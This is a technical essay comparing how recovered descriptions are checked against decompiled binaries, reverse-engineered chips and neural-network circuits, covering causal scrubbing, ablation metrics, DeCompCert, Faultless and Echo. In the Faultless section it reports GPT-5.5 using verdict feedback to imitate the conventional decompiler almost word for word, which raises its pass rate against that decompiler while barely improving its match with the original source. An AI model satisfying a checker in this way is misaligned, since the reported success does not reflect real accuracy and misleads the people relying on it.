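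On the name task in GPT-2 small, several methods reach a CMD of 0.03, while random circuits score 0.75. The formula gives 0.75 if circuits reproduce nothing until they hold half the network's edges and then improve steadily, so beating a random circuit of a few hundred edges is easy. Because the area is computed over k itself, a method whose circuits did nothing at up to 2% of edges and matched perfectly from 5% would also score about 0.03. CMD therefore gives little information about very small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read.

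### Testing the stated steps

All these scores apply only to a list of parts, so a researcher who found the right attention heads but misdescribed what they do would get the same score as one who described them correctly. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the description.

Suppose a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D combines the two results with "or", and part C and the third number don't matter. A's check is true on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, a tester running the network on (5, 6, 7) can replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), and C's with its activity on any input, without changing the network's output.

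Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps in one run, working backwards from the output. For each part named in the hypothesis, the tester draws a random input on which that part should have the same value under the hypothesis, then does the same for the parts that feed it. The tester repeats this process many times and compares the network's performance with the swaps to its normal performance.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, where 100% is its normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. The full version, which made more specific claims and so permitted more swaps, recovered 72%. The simple textbook account of the phrase-repeating circuit, in a two-layer network, recovered only 35%. Adding more pathways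 raised this to 86%.

Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis right. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no swaps, so it scores perfectly, much as a gate-by-gate copy of a netlist passes a formal equivalence check. If two features of the input always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress the behaviour.

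Interchange interventions, used in the second half of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, also require the hypothesis to predict a change in the output. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The researcher runs it on 17 + 25 but replaces the activity thought to represent the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. The output should change from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, one method of locating the carry produced the predicted answers 65% of the time in its best layer.

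Nobody has settled what such percentages mean. A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, one of its creators admitted being confused about how to interpret the numbers. In another comment on the work, Buck Shlegeris said that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model.

### How far the analyst's choices decide the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) provides the first systematic evidence of a problem. It lists six choices in any ablation test, such as whether to overwrite whole parts or single connections, which values to use, and whether to overwrite at every word or only at some. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

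Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it with other reasonable settings, and some results exceeded 100% or fell below 0%. Overwriting connections instead of whole parts raised the score, and patching instead of using averages lowered it. The setting that best matched Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit gave a median well above 100%.

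Some of this variation is legitimate, because the replacement values partly define the task. Miller and colleagues advise zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. But the 87% score describes both the circuit and the procedure, so researchers cannot compare it with a score from a different procedure.

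*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured the effect of varying all the choices together. Mahale framed the question around the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Two competent analysts should presumably write compatible documents. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan and varied seven things: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement activity, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One discovery objective crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, all on the name task in GPT-2 small.

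In 7,561 cases the procedure returned a circuit. A fixed program turned each one into a short claim about which layers do the work and how widely it is spread. With N claims in total and n_c claims of type c, the flip rate is the chance that two of them, picked at random, differ:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim was that the behaviour was located in early layers (41.1% of cases), followed by late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The choice of metric had the most influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when the metric was fixed.

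The headline figure overstates the disagreement between careful analysts. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and another 36% had 5,000 or 10,000, and analysts will make different claims about circuits that differ this much in size. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, and few analysts would offer a circuit that picks the right name half the time. Mahale also reports a fairer comparison, among circuits of equal size and with size left out of the claim. The flip rate was then 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. Discovered circuits therefore carry some information about location, but two analysts would still disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time. The study covers one model and one task, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

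Other researchers want the field to settle such disputes through common procedures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, with guidelines to be developed from it. It also proposes recording which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, but deliberately doesn't set specific rules.

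Under Mahale's rule, the analyst declares all the defensible settings, runs the analysis with each, and may file a claim only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the results supports it, where α is a chosen tolerance. At the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, the claim needed 80% support and had 41.1%. The rule measures whether analysts agree, and they could all agree on a wrong answer if their shared tools were flawed. Some of the measurement is becoming routine. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores a circuit's faithfulness and how well the circuit holds up under resampled data and other replacement prompts.

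### Running the network in states it never enters

Decompiler tests run the original program and its copy as a user would. But an ablation test gives the parts of a circuit combinations of signals that no prompt produces. A high score might then mean that the circuit works well on unusual inputs, not that it is the mechanism the network normally uses.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on two scores. The first was faithfulness, measured by divergence on one set of prompts. The second was how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score under patching gave the intact model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

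Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. Geng and colleagues measured the answers with the rest of the network patched too, so neither score describes how the circuit behaves when the rest of the network runs normally. The scores also measure different things, since probabilities can shift a lot without changing the top answer. Circuits that they made by editing published ones provide better evidence. On a task that involves completing a year range with a later year, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% under patching to 53.4% under zero ablation. The circuits and their answer scores were the same in both cases, so the replacement values must have caused the difference. Restoring selected signals from the intact network corrected 96 of 100 misrankings chosen for this experiment.

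Defenders of ablation have a good answer to the zero-ablation result: they can use patching instead. Mueller and colleagues point out that patching only gives a part values that it actually takes on some input. But when several parts are patched, their combined values may not occur together on any single input. For example, the fullest causal scrubbing test on the parentheses task mixed activity from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

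Redwood Research argues that calling a part unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would survive its deletion. Replacing the part's activity with its activity on a random other input removes that information while keeping the part's usual range of values. If performance falls, something in the hypothesis is wrong, even if the fall exaggerates how wrong.

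Researchers also have no obvious way to test these claims without interventions. Every part of the network is active on every prompt, and watching it run shows which activity accompanies an answer but not which activity causes it. A researcher could write the stated algorithm as a separate program and test it like decompiled code, but this would show only whether the program's outputs match the network's.

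### Set against good practice for decompiled code

The intact network is a fixed reference for testing a neural circuit because it gives an answer for any prompt, just as the original binary gives an output for any input. Many metrics, however, give more credit for the correct answer than for the network's own answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the network's errors. Under mean ablation, circuits for the name task matched GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit by Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The model made 225 errors in a test set of 26,000 prompts, too few to affect an average much.

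A circuit that matches a model's correct answers more often than its errors has the same fault as a decompiler that silently corrects a program's bugs. Near-ties explain some of this gap on certain tasks, but on the name task the gap persisted when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers given with similar confidence. As a partial remedy, they added 63 head-and-position combinations to the circuit. This raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered its match on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Testers could immediately start reporting the two rates separately.

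The input distribution is usually explicit as well, because researchers generate prompts from templates. A neural circuit test needs a second distribution, for the replacement activity. Mueller and colleagues specify both distributions by pairing each prompt with a predetermined replacement prompt. They also keep a private test set with names that do not appear in the public data. Sample sizes are often small. Khadka used 20 prompt pairs per behaviour, and by the 3/n bound, even 20 perfect matches would be consistent with disagreement on up to about 15% of prompts.

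Researchers seldom search for counterexamples, though they could. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso in which good averages hid large disagreements on individual prompts. SymDec's logic solver would handle a network's floating-point arithmetic poorly. But many circuit discovery methods already calculate how small changes in activity affect the output, and similar calculations could guide a search for prompts on which the circuit fails. Redwood Research suggests a different kind of adversary, one that adds detail to a hypothesis where doing so changes the result most, to expose what the hypothesis left out.

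Analysts can also set a rule for when an explanation fails. One confirmed difference in output is enough to reject decompiled code. Neural circuits get a score, but there is no agreed pass mark. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing is used inconsistently, because it permits only swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, yet its users accept hypotheses when the swaps do some harm. Mahale fixed the pass mark before testing, but choosing a sensible number is harder without knowing what the explanation is for. One of the creators of causal scrubbing proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

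Test coverage in software has no clear counterpart for neural circuits. A program's tests can miss a branch, but every prompt runs all the attention heads and layers of GPT-2 small, so a count of the parts exercised would reach 100% after one prompt. Barez and colleagues define "behavioural coverage" as the share of prompts on which overwriting the circuit has at least a minimum effect. This measures how widely the circuit matters, but does not show which situations the prompts missed.

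If a hypothesis names definite variables, a tester can check which combinations of their values the prompts have produced. Three yes-or-no variables, for example, have at most eight combinations, so any gaps are easy to see. However, this check covers only the cases that the hypothesis describes. A fuzzer that runs an original binary can target the binary's own branches, including those the decompiler got wrong. A network has no such list of branches, so testers cannot use one to find cases that the hypothesis leaves out.

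## Can decompiled code be proved faithful to the binary?

Tests prove nothing about untried inputs, and SymDec's search for disagreements often ran out of time. A proof would cover every input, but proving a whole decompiler correct is a huge job, and nobody knows how to do it for a decompiler built from a language model. Compiler engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, and they proved each of the compiler's outputs correct instead of the compiler itself.

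### Checking the translation instead of the translator

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced and named this approach in *Translation Validation* (1998). They objected to proving a compiler correct in advance because even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the design. A validator instead runs after every compilation and tries to prove that the compiled program correctly implements the source program. If it succeeds, it writes out the proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. If it fails, it produces a counterexample. The compiler can contain any number of bugs because the final decision depends on the small checker, which Pnueli and colleagues wanted to be almost "verifiable by inspection".

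Their example is a program in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, which a code generator translates into C. The program reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. The C version runs the following steps over and over (simplified here), with Z starting at 1:

```
h = (Z <= 1)
if h: read F
if h: N = F    else: N = Z - 1
write N
Z = N
```

Given the inputs 3 and 5, both programs output 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The SIGNAL program produces each output in a single step, but the C program takes several, and partway through them its variables hold a mixture of old and new values. The validator therefore compares the two programs only when the C program is about to run its last line. At that moment N holds the new number and Z the previous one, as in the SIGNAL program.

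To show that the programs agree however long they run, the validator needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the C program's run. Part of the invariant is that, at the last line, N equals F if h is true and Z − 1 if h is false. The validator checks that the invariant holds at the start and that no line of the C program can make it false. It also checks that the C program starts in a state that corresponds to a legal start of the SIGNAL program, and that each C step corresponds to a legal SIGNAL step or to a pause. Each check concerns one step, so a finite number of checks covers a run of any length.

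Finding an invariant usually takes human ingenuity. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because they knew how this code generator arranges its loops. Each loop determines which inputs to read, reads them, computes the outputs, writes them and updates the stored values. They concluded that a validator has to be tailored to one translator.

### Running CompCert backwards

CompCert uses translation validation itself, to check how it assigns values to hardware registers. DeCompCert, which appeared in November 2026, applies the method in the opposite direction. The assembly code is given and the source is missing, so an untrusted program proposes source code, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The designers proved the checker correct in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a proof by computer. DeCompCert climbs back through CompCert's intermediate languages in nine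 stages, as *DeCompCert* describes:

| Stage | What it recovers | What justifies the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls, branches and stack operations, from patterns of instructions | Recompiling gives exactly the supplied assembly |
| 2 | Named stack slots, from numeric offsets | Recompiling gives exactly the code from stage 1 |
| 3 | A graph of possible jumps, from a flat list of instructions | A proof of the method itself |
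| 4 | Temporary values, from registers and stack slots | CompCert's own checker for register assignment |
| 5 | Expressions and statements | A proof of the method itself |
| 6 | General operations, from processor-specific ones | A proof of the method itself |
| 7 | Variables that have an address in memory | Recompiling gives the same code, up to proved clean-ups |
| 8 | Types | The same |
| 9 | C code that a compiler accepts | The same |

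In the first stage, the proposer takes the assembly program P_A and produces a candidate program P_M in the language one level up. The checker then runs CompCert's translation step on P_M and accepts only if the result is identical to P_A. CompCert's designers had already proved that this step preserves behaviour, so P_A does whatever P_M does, even if the proposer found P_M by guessing. In the second stage, the proposer guesses the size of a function's stack area, because CompCert rounds this size up and several original sizes lead to the same final one. DeCompCert tries the candidates from the largest down, recompiling each until one reproduces the code it was given.

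Exact equality is too strict for some of the later stages, because two programs can differ in the names of temporary values or the arrangement of jumps and still behave identically. DeCompCert also does not require its finished C code to recompile to the original assembly. A weaker condition, called a simulation, links all nine stages.

### How a simulation relation works

Let H be the recovered, higher-level program and L the lower-level program it came from. A state of a program is everything it currently holds in variables, registers and memory, together with its position in the code. A simulation relation pairs states of H with states of L so that three conditions hold:

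- **Start:** every starting state of H is paired with a starting state of L.
- **Step:** if two states are paired and H takes a step, L can take zero or more steps that produce the same observable events and end in a state paired with H's new one.
- **Finish:** if H has finished, the paired state of L has finished with the same result.

A function that adds two numbers, x and y, shows how the pairing works. In this illustration from *DeCompCert*, the lower-level code makes some unnecessary moves:

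```
recovered (H):    r3 = r1 + r2

lower-level (L):  X19 = X0
                  stack[0] = X1
                  X20 = stack[0]
                  X0 = X19 + X20
```

L copies x from register X0 to X19, stores y on the stack, and loads it back into X20. The relation pairs r1 with X0 and then with X19. It pairs r2 with X1, then with the stack slot, then with X20. Since paired locations hold equal values, H's single addition and L's final instruction produce the same sum.

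Sometimes H takes a step that L does not need to match, such as a jump to the next label. If L could go forever without taking a step, a recovered program in an infinite loop of empty jumps would count as a match for any assembly. The proof therefore assigns a whole number to each pair of states and requires it to decrease with every unmatched step. Because the number cannot decrease forever, L must eventually take a step.

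Simulations also chain together, so if the C code simulates stage 8's output, which simulates stage 7's, and so on down to the assembly, then the C code simulates the assembly. A single proved checker reruns the whole chain before DeCompCert returns anything, because an unproved search program might otherwise combine pieces from different attempts.

### What the theorem guarantees, and in which direction

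The main theorem applies to every C program that DeCompCert accepts. For each behaviour B of the C program, the assembly has a behaviour that is either identical to B or, if the C program goes wrong, matches B up to that point. This is what the earlier table calls refinement, since the C program's defined behaviours are all among the assembly's behaviours.

To apply a conclusion about the C code to the assembly, an analyst needs a guarantee in the opposite direction, from the C code to the assembly. DeCompCert provides this only when the C program is safe, meaning it never does anything the C language leaves undefined. A second theorem states that a safe recovered program has exactly the same observable behaviours as the assembly.

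Division shows why the condition matters. On a 64-bit Arm processor, dividing an integer by zero gives zero, but in C the result is undefined. So even if the C expression `x / y` recompiles to exactly the original division instruction, the two still differ in meaning when `y` is 0, because a correct compiler may translate the undefined case into anything.

DeCompCert's stronger guarantee, which requires the recovered code to be safe, can be achieved but is probably uncommon in practice. The DeCompCert paper proves safety for one small checksum program by having Rocq check all 97 of its states. It also tests 23 recovered programs that gave the right results when compiled and run, this time using CompCert's interpreter, which stops at undefined behaviour. Two finished as expected, 15 got stuck or hit undefined behaviour, and the interpreter could not handle the other 6. For the 15, the theorem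 covers the run only up to the point where the C program goes wrong.

### How often DeCompCert succeeds

The evaluation used assembly compiled from about 2.16 million lines of C in 16 applications. DeCompCert processed it in units called contexts, mostly single source files. Success depended heavily on whether DeCompCert had the functions' signatures, meaning the number and types of their arguments and results. Assembly code does not record these, so a 64-bit value in a register could be a number or a memory address.

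| Source of the signatures | Contexts accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the original compilation | 3,173 of 3,173 | 100% |
| DeCompCert's inference from the assembly | 1,874 of 3,164 | 59.2% |
| The same, plus declarations of system functions | 2,218 of 3,164 | 70.1% |
| The same, plus suggestions from the decompiler IDA | 2,407 of 3,164 | 76.1% |
| Full portfolio | 2,606 of 3,164 | 82.4% |

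When every attempt at a context fails, the tool returns no certified code. The analyst can see that it failed, whereas a conventional decompiler might have returned plausible but wrong code. The 82.4% figure combines runs with different procedures and longer time limits, so it is closer to the best result so far than to what a single run would achieve.

The rows without known signatures cover only unoptimised code. DeCompCert also achieved the top row's 100% on optimised code, but some of that score may come from tuning on the 16 applications. After freezing the tool, the designers obtained new versions of two of the programs, Lua and zlib. With signatures supplied, the tool recovered all 49 contexts compiled without optimisation but only 7 of 49 compiled with it.

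DeCompCert's guarantee also makes its output less readable. The recovered C has about 4 times as many tokens as the original and declares about 17 times as many local variables. On a sample of 100 zlib functions, its text differed more from the original source than Ghidra's did.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its intended result. For DeCompCert's proved core, this consists of Rocq's proof-checking kernel, CompCert's formal definitions of what C and assembly programs do, and CompCert's existing assumptions. The programs that propose candidates are outside the trusted base. If one of them infers a wrong type, the checker may reject a good reconstruction, but it cannot certify a false one.

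However, the theorem starts from assembly that already has signatures attached. Anyone who starts with an ordinary assembly file must also trust the parser and the chosen signatures. Wrong signatures can be consistent enough to pass every check, and then the theorem is about a slightly different program from the one in the file. Of 15 accepted contexts from zlib, only 3 had signatures that all matched the originals. The proof also doesn't cover the program that prints the final C text, the assembler, the linker or any other compiler that the analyst uses on the result.

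DeCompCert is also restricted to CompCert's output for one family of processors. Its checkers rerun CompCert's translation steps or rely on theorems about them, so the checkers would not work on assembly from another compiler. *DeCompCert* presents the tool as a way to audit CompCert-built software whose source is no longer available, which is a much narrower task than analysing an unknown binary.

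### Checking a neural decompiler against a conventional one

Most binaries of interest to analysts were not compiled with CompCert, and language models now write some of the most readable decompiled code. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) gives an example of an error in such code. The original function scores each item in a list and returns the highest score. The model's version uses one variable for both the current score and the best so far, so it always returns the last item's score. This incorrect version still gets 0.905 on CodeBERTScore, a measure of code similarity on which an identical copy would get 1.

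Analysts often cannot test a function produced by a neural decompiler, because it will not compile without the definitions of the other functions it calls, and running it is dangerous if it comes from malware. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes a checker that compares the neural decompiler's C code with a conventional decompiler's, without running either. The conventional decompiler's output is harder to read, but its errors tend to follow known patterns.

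Faultless deliberately uses a loose notion of equivalence. A conventional decompiler may give a variable 64 bits where the original had 32, or return a leftover value from a function that should return nothing. A strict checker would then reject even a neural decompilation identical to the lost source. To avoid this, Faultless can ignore extra arguments, and it can skip comparing return values if only one function returns anything. Function names may differ as long as they correspond one to one. Faultless also ignores the order of calls to other functions, so a function that prints "a" and then "b" counts as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a".

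Some of this looseness could hide serious errors. Where possible, Faultless treats integers as whole numbers of unlimited size, so sums never wrap round. The faulty buffer check described earlier differs from the correct one only when a sum wraps round, so the two are equivalent in this mode. Faultless switches to fixed-width numbers if either function manipulates individual bits, so an analyst looking for security flaws would need to know which mode produced the verdict.

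### Matching loops by induction

Loops are the main obstacle to proving programs equivalent, since a loop may run any number of times. Instead of unrolling loops as Alive2 does, Faultless examines one arbitrary pass through the loop, with an unknown in place of each variable that the loop changes. Take two ways of processing a text one character at a time:

```
for (i = 0; i < len; i++)  write(str + i);

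j = 0;
while (j < size) { write(ptr + j);  j = j + 1; }
```

The variables `i` and `j` both start at 0, and each loop adds 1 per pass, so by induction they are equal on every pass, however long the text is. The loops also continue under the same condition, because `len` and `size` are the same argument under different names. The two loops therefore write the same characters.

This reasoning requires each loop in one function to match a loop in the other. It would fail on the earlier triangular-number example, because the artifact has a loop and the corrected description D, though equivalent, has none. Optimising compilers also break this matching when they split or unroll loops. Dramko and colleagues therefore asked the language model GPT-5.5 to keep the loop structure of the conventional decompiler's code. On optimised code, this raised the share of GPT-5.5's decompilations that Faultless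 could verify from 72.8% to 78.1%, excluding crashes.

### "Unable to show equivalent" does not mean "different"

Faultless returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". The second verdict covers both functions that differ and equivalent functions that the tool cannot prove equivalent. To see how often it fails on equivalent code, Dramko and colleagues gave it 1,565 original functions, each paired with a conventional decompilation of its unoptimised machine code. Each pair should be equivalent unless the decompiler made an error. Faultless proved equivalence for 51.4% of the pairs, could not prove it for 31.6%, and crashed on the rest. On optimised code, it proved equivalence for 43% to 45%.

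They then examined 30 of the unproved pairs by hand. The decompiler had made a real mistake in only 4. Another 9 proofs failed because of fundamental limits of the method, and the remaining 17 failed for ordinary reasons such as bugs in Faultless, faults in the dataset and unsupported features of C.

A second experiment compared a neural decompiler's output with the original source for 881 functions that came with tests:

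| | Equivalent | Unable to show equivalent | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| At least one test failed | 6 | 70 | 31 |

More than half of the functions in the middle column passed their tests. The 6 in the bottom-left cell matter more, because Faultless accepted them as equivalent but they failed their tests. A failed test normally proves a difference. The test itself caused one of the failures, but Faultless was wrong about the other 5 functions. Most of these errors came from loops that write through a changing memory address. For example, Faultless accepts a function that sets every item in a linked list to 0 as equivalent to one that sets every item to 1. Five errors in 531 acceptances is a low rate, though the tests would not have caught every error. These errors make an acceptance from Faultless weaker evidence than one from DeCompCert, whose checker comes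 with a proof.

When Faultless validates a neural decompilation, its trusted base also includes the conventional decompiler. If that decompiler translates the binary incorrectly and the language model reproduces the error, their outputs will match.

Copying became a problem when Dramko and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback. After each rejection, GPT-5.5 received the reason and could try again, up to three times. On unoptimised code, the share of its versions that matched the conventional decompilation rose from 73.5% to 92.1%, while the share that matched the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. Some corrections were real, such as restoring a missing function call. But the model also went back to imitating the conventional decompiler, in extreme cases almost word for word, and discarded the readable names and structures that were the reason for using a language model. A checker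 that compares only behaviour cannot prevent this, which is why Efe and colleagues added a limit on the size of recovered hardware designs.

### Recompiling to the identical binary

Matching decompilation avoids most of the reasoning about equivalence. *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (2019) states the standard as an equation. If Γ is the compiler, P the lost source and P′ the recovered source, then

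Γ(P′) = Γ(P).

The analyst can check this without P, because Γ(P) is the binary they already have. Video-game enthusiasts have long worked to this standard when reconstructing the lost source code of classic games. *Decaf* also mentions Decomperson, a study that ran a large competition to observe how experts refine their attempts towards an identical binary. It cites a system by Schulte and colleagues as well, which searched for matching code by genetic programming, a method that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate programs.

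A match is very strong evidence because identical binaries behave identically on every input, so the analyst needs no test distribution, loop limit or solver. This holds even if the compiler has bugs. The compiler's correctness matters only when the analyst reads P′ as C and expects the binary to do what the C language prescribes. The division example then applies, and P′ may also contain behaviour that C leaves undefined but the binary fixes in one particular way. A match also doesn't show that P′ is what the programmer wrote.

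*Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A small language model generates source code and compiler settings. Echo compiles the code with those settings, compares the result with the target and uses the differences to guide the next attempt. In one case, the target treated a character as an unsigned number and the candidate treated it as signed. The two therefore used different load instructions, and that difference showed what to repair.

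Other differences are much harder to interpret. In another case, the candidate tested whether a number was divisible by 3 or 5, but the original tested for 11 or 13. Compilers avoid slow division instructions, so the machine code did not contain the number 11. To test for divisibility by 11, it multiplied the number by 3,123,612,579, kept the lowest 32 bits and compared the result with 390,451,572. This works because 11 × 3,123,612,579 is exactly one more than a multiple of 2³². Echo passes such cases to a larger language model that can do the arithmetic.

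Echo's standard is slightly looser than byte-for-byte identity. It applies to one function at a time and replaces addresses, which change when a function moves, with consistent labels. Instructions, constants and the identity of each called function must still match. On benchmarks, Echo found 2.43 times as many exact matches as GPT-5.6, the strongest alternative. GPT-5.6 had one attempt per function, while Echo's models had up to 200, so the ratio reflects searching with feedback as much as it reflects the models. On the Mirai malware, Echo matched 2.75 times as many functions as GPT-5.6.

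Bi and colleagues also argue for a weaker claim, that the matching parts of an imperfect candidate deserve trust. Across about 30,000 candidates, those whose machine code was closer to the target generally passed their tests more often. But the candidate with the wrong divisors differed from its target only in a few constants, and it computed something else. A near match is therefore useful for guiding a search, but it does not limit how wrong the result can be.

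### Why training has no round trip

Proposing a mechanism claim can also be separated from checking it in neural networks, without much difficulty. The claim could come from a researcher's hunch, a circuit discovery algorithm or a language model, and its origin would not matter if an independent check were strong enough. Causal scrubbing already accepts hypotheses from any source, but no theorem links passing the test to the hypothesis being true.

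The round trip requires the analyst to rerun the translator that produced the artifact on the recovered description. This is already hard for binaries, because it takes the right compiler and settings, and *Decaf* notes that an unavailable compiler could make a perfect match difficult. Networks present a more basic obstacle. A compiler takes in a program, which states the algorithm, whereas training starts from examples, a measure of error and initial parameters that are usually random, none of which states the algorithm the network ends up using. An analyst who believes that a network adds numbers by carrying digits therefore can't give that description to the training process and get parameters back.

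Rerunning the training would not help support the analyst's description of the network. With the same data in the same order, the same initial values and suitably controlled hardware, the rerun could reproduce the parameters exactly. That would confirm the record of how the network was made, but not the description, because the rerun doesn't use it.

A given algorithm also has no single set of parameters. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. An analyst could cancel out differences in neuron order, much as Echo cancels out addresses. But training runs that begin from different random values can also produce networks that differ in ways no reordering removes, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that leave the algorithm unchanged. Even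 a tool that compiled algorithms into parameters would not provide a round trip for an ordinary network, because that network's parameters come from training rather than from the tool.

The lack of a known translator also weakens checks that need no recompilation. Pnueli and colleagues could find invariants because they knew how their code generator arranged its loops, and Faultless relies on compilation usually preserving loops. Interpretability researchers have no comparable account of how training arranges an algorithm in a network, so they have little to guide the design of a validator.

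A simulation relation may still be possible, because it requires only two systems with states and steps. DeCompCert's third, fifth and sixth stages rely on such relations and don't recompile anything. For a neural network, the analyst would pair patterns of activity with the variables of a stated algorithm, and layers with its steps. Causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal model simplifies another, requires a similar pairing. The analyst would then have to prove that each layer preserves the pairing for every input in the declared domain. Patching experiments test such pairings on a sample of inputs.

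## How is a description recovered from a chip checked against its gates?

DeCompCert's proof starts from assembly code, which an analyst can read exactly. A hardware engineer starts from a chip and has to reconstruct its netlist from photographs before recovering any RTL. A solver can often prove that the RTL matches the netlist on every input, but the evidence that the netlist matches the chip is much weaker.

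### From silicon to netlist

Karadağ and colleagues divide the first half into five stages. In sample preparation, the engineer removes the package, usually with acid, and takes off the chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. An electron microscope then photographs each layer in overlapping tiles, and software stitches these together and lines up the layers. In the fourth stage, segmentation, software labels each region of the images as a wire, a via (a vertical connection between layers) or part of a transistor. In the final stage, netlist extraction, the wires and vias are traced to identify which gates the transistors form. Designers assemble most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts for gates such as NAND, so software can often recognise a gate by comparing its image with a reference pattern.

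Errors can enter at any stage and carry through to later ones. Dust can cover part of the circuit. Uneven etching leaves residue in some places and eats into the layer in others. The residue worsens the build-up of electric charge under the microscope's beam, which degrades the image. In poor images, software confuses thin wires that run close together. Mislabeling a few pixels during segmentation can add a false connection to the netlist (a short circuit) or remove a real one (an open circuit). According to Karadağ and colleagues, a perfect netlist requires several samples of the same chip, and people will still have to correct the software's output by hand.

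Researchers mostly report how many pixels the software labelled correctly, which doesn't measure these errors well. A gap of a few pixels can cut a wire, while thousands of wrong pixels along ragged edges may not affect the circuit. A better metric counts only electrically significant differences, but few researchers use it.

A small circuit shows what one misread wire can do. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Four of them make an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1:

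```
n1 = NAND(a, b)
n2 = NAND(a, n1)
n3 = NAND(b, n1)
y  = NAND(n2, n3)
```

Suppose the wires carrying `a` and `n1` run side by side, and the software connects the third gate to `a` instead of `n1`. The netlist then has `n3 = NAND(b, a)`, and the circuit outputs `a` and ignores `b`. A check for unconnected wires would find no error. An engineer who looked at these four gates might find it odd that they only copy an input, but in a netlist of a million gates, anyone is unlikely to look.

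### Comparing real chips with their layouts

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, measured how reliably images of real chips reveal such discrepancies. They used four chips with 3,410,580 cells in total and smallest features of about 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). The team made ten changes to each file. Four replaced a working gate with a filler cell, which performs no logic, and six replaced a gate with one of the wrong type. A second team photographed the chips and searched for mismatches without knowing where they were.

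| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Unlisted gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong gate types found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, so only about one flag in 15 was real. There were still few enough flags to check by hand. But the task was much easier than recovering an unknown netlist, because the design file listed the cell expected at each position and the team compared only the cells, not the wiring above them.

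All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the noisiest images. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, asked whether better images would solve the problem. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to suppress noise, then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Their similarity score is the share of vias in the two cells that line up. If 12 of 16 line up, the score is 0.75.

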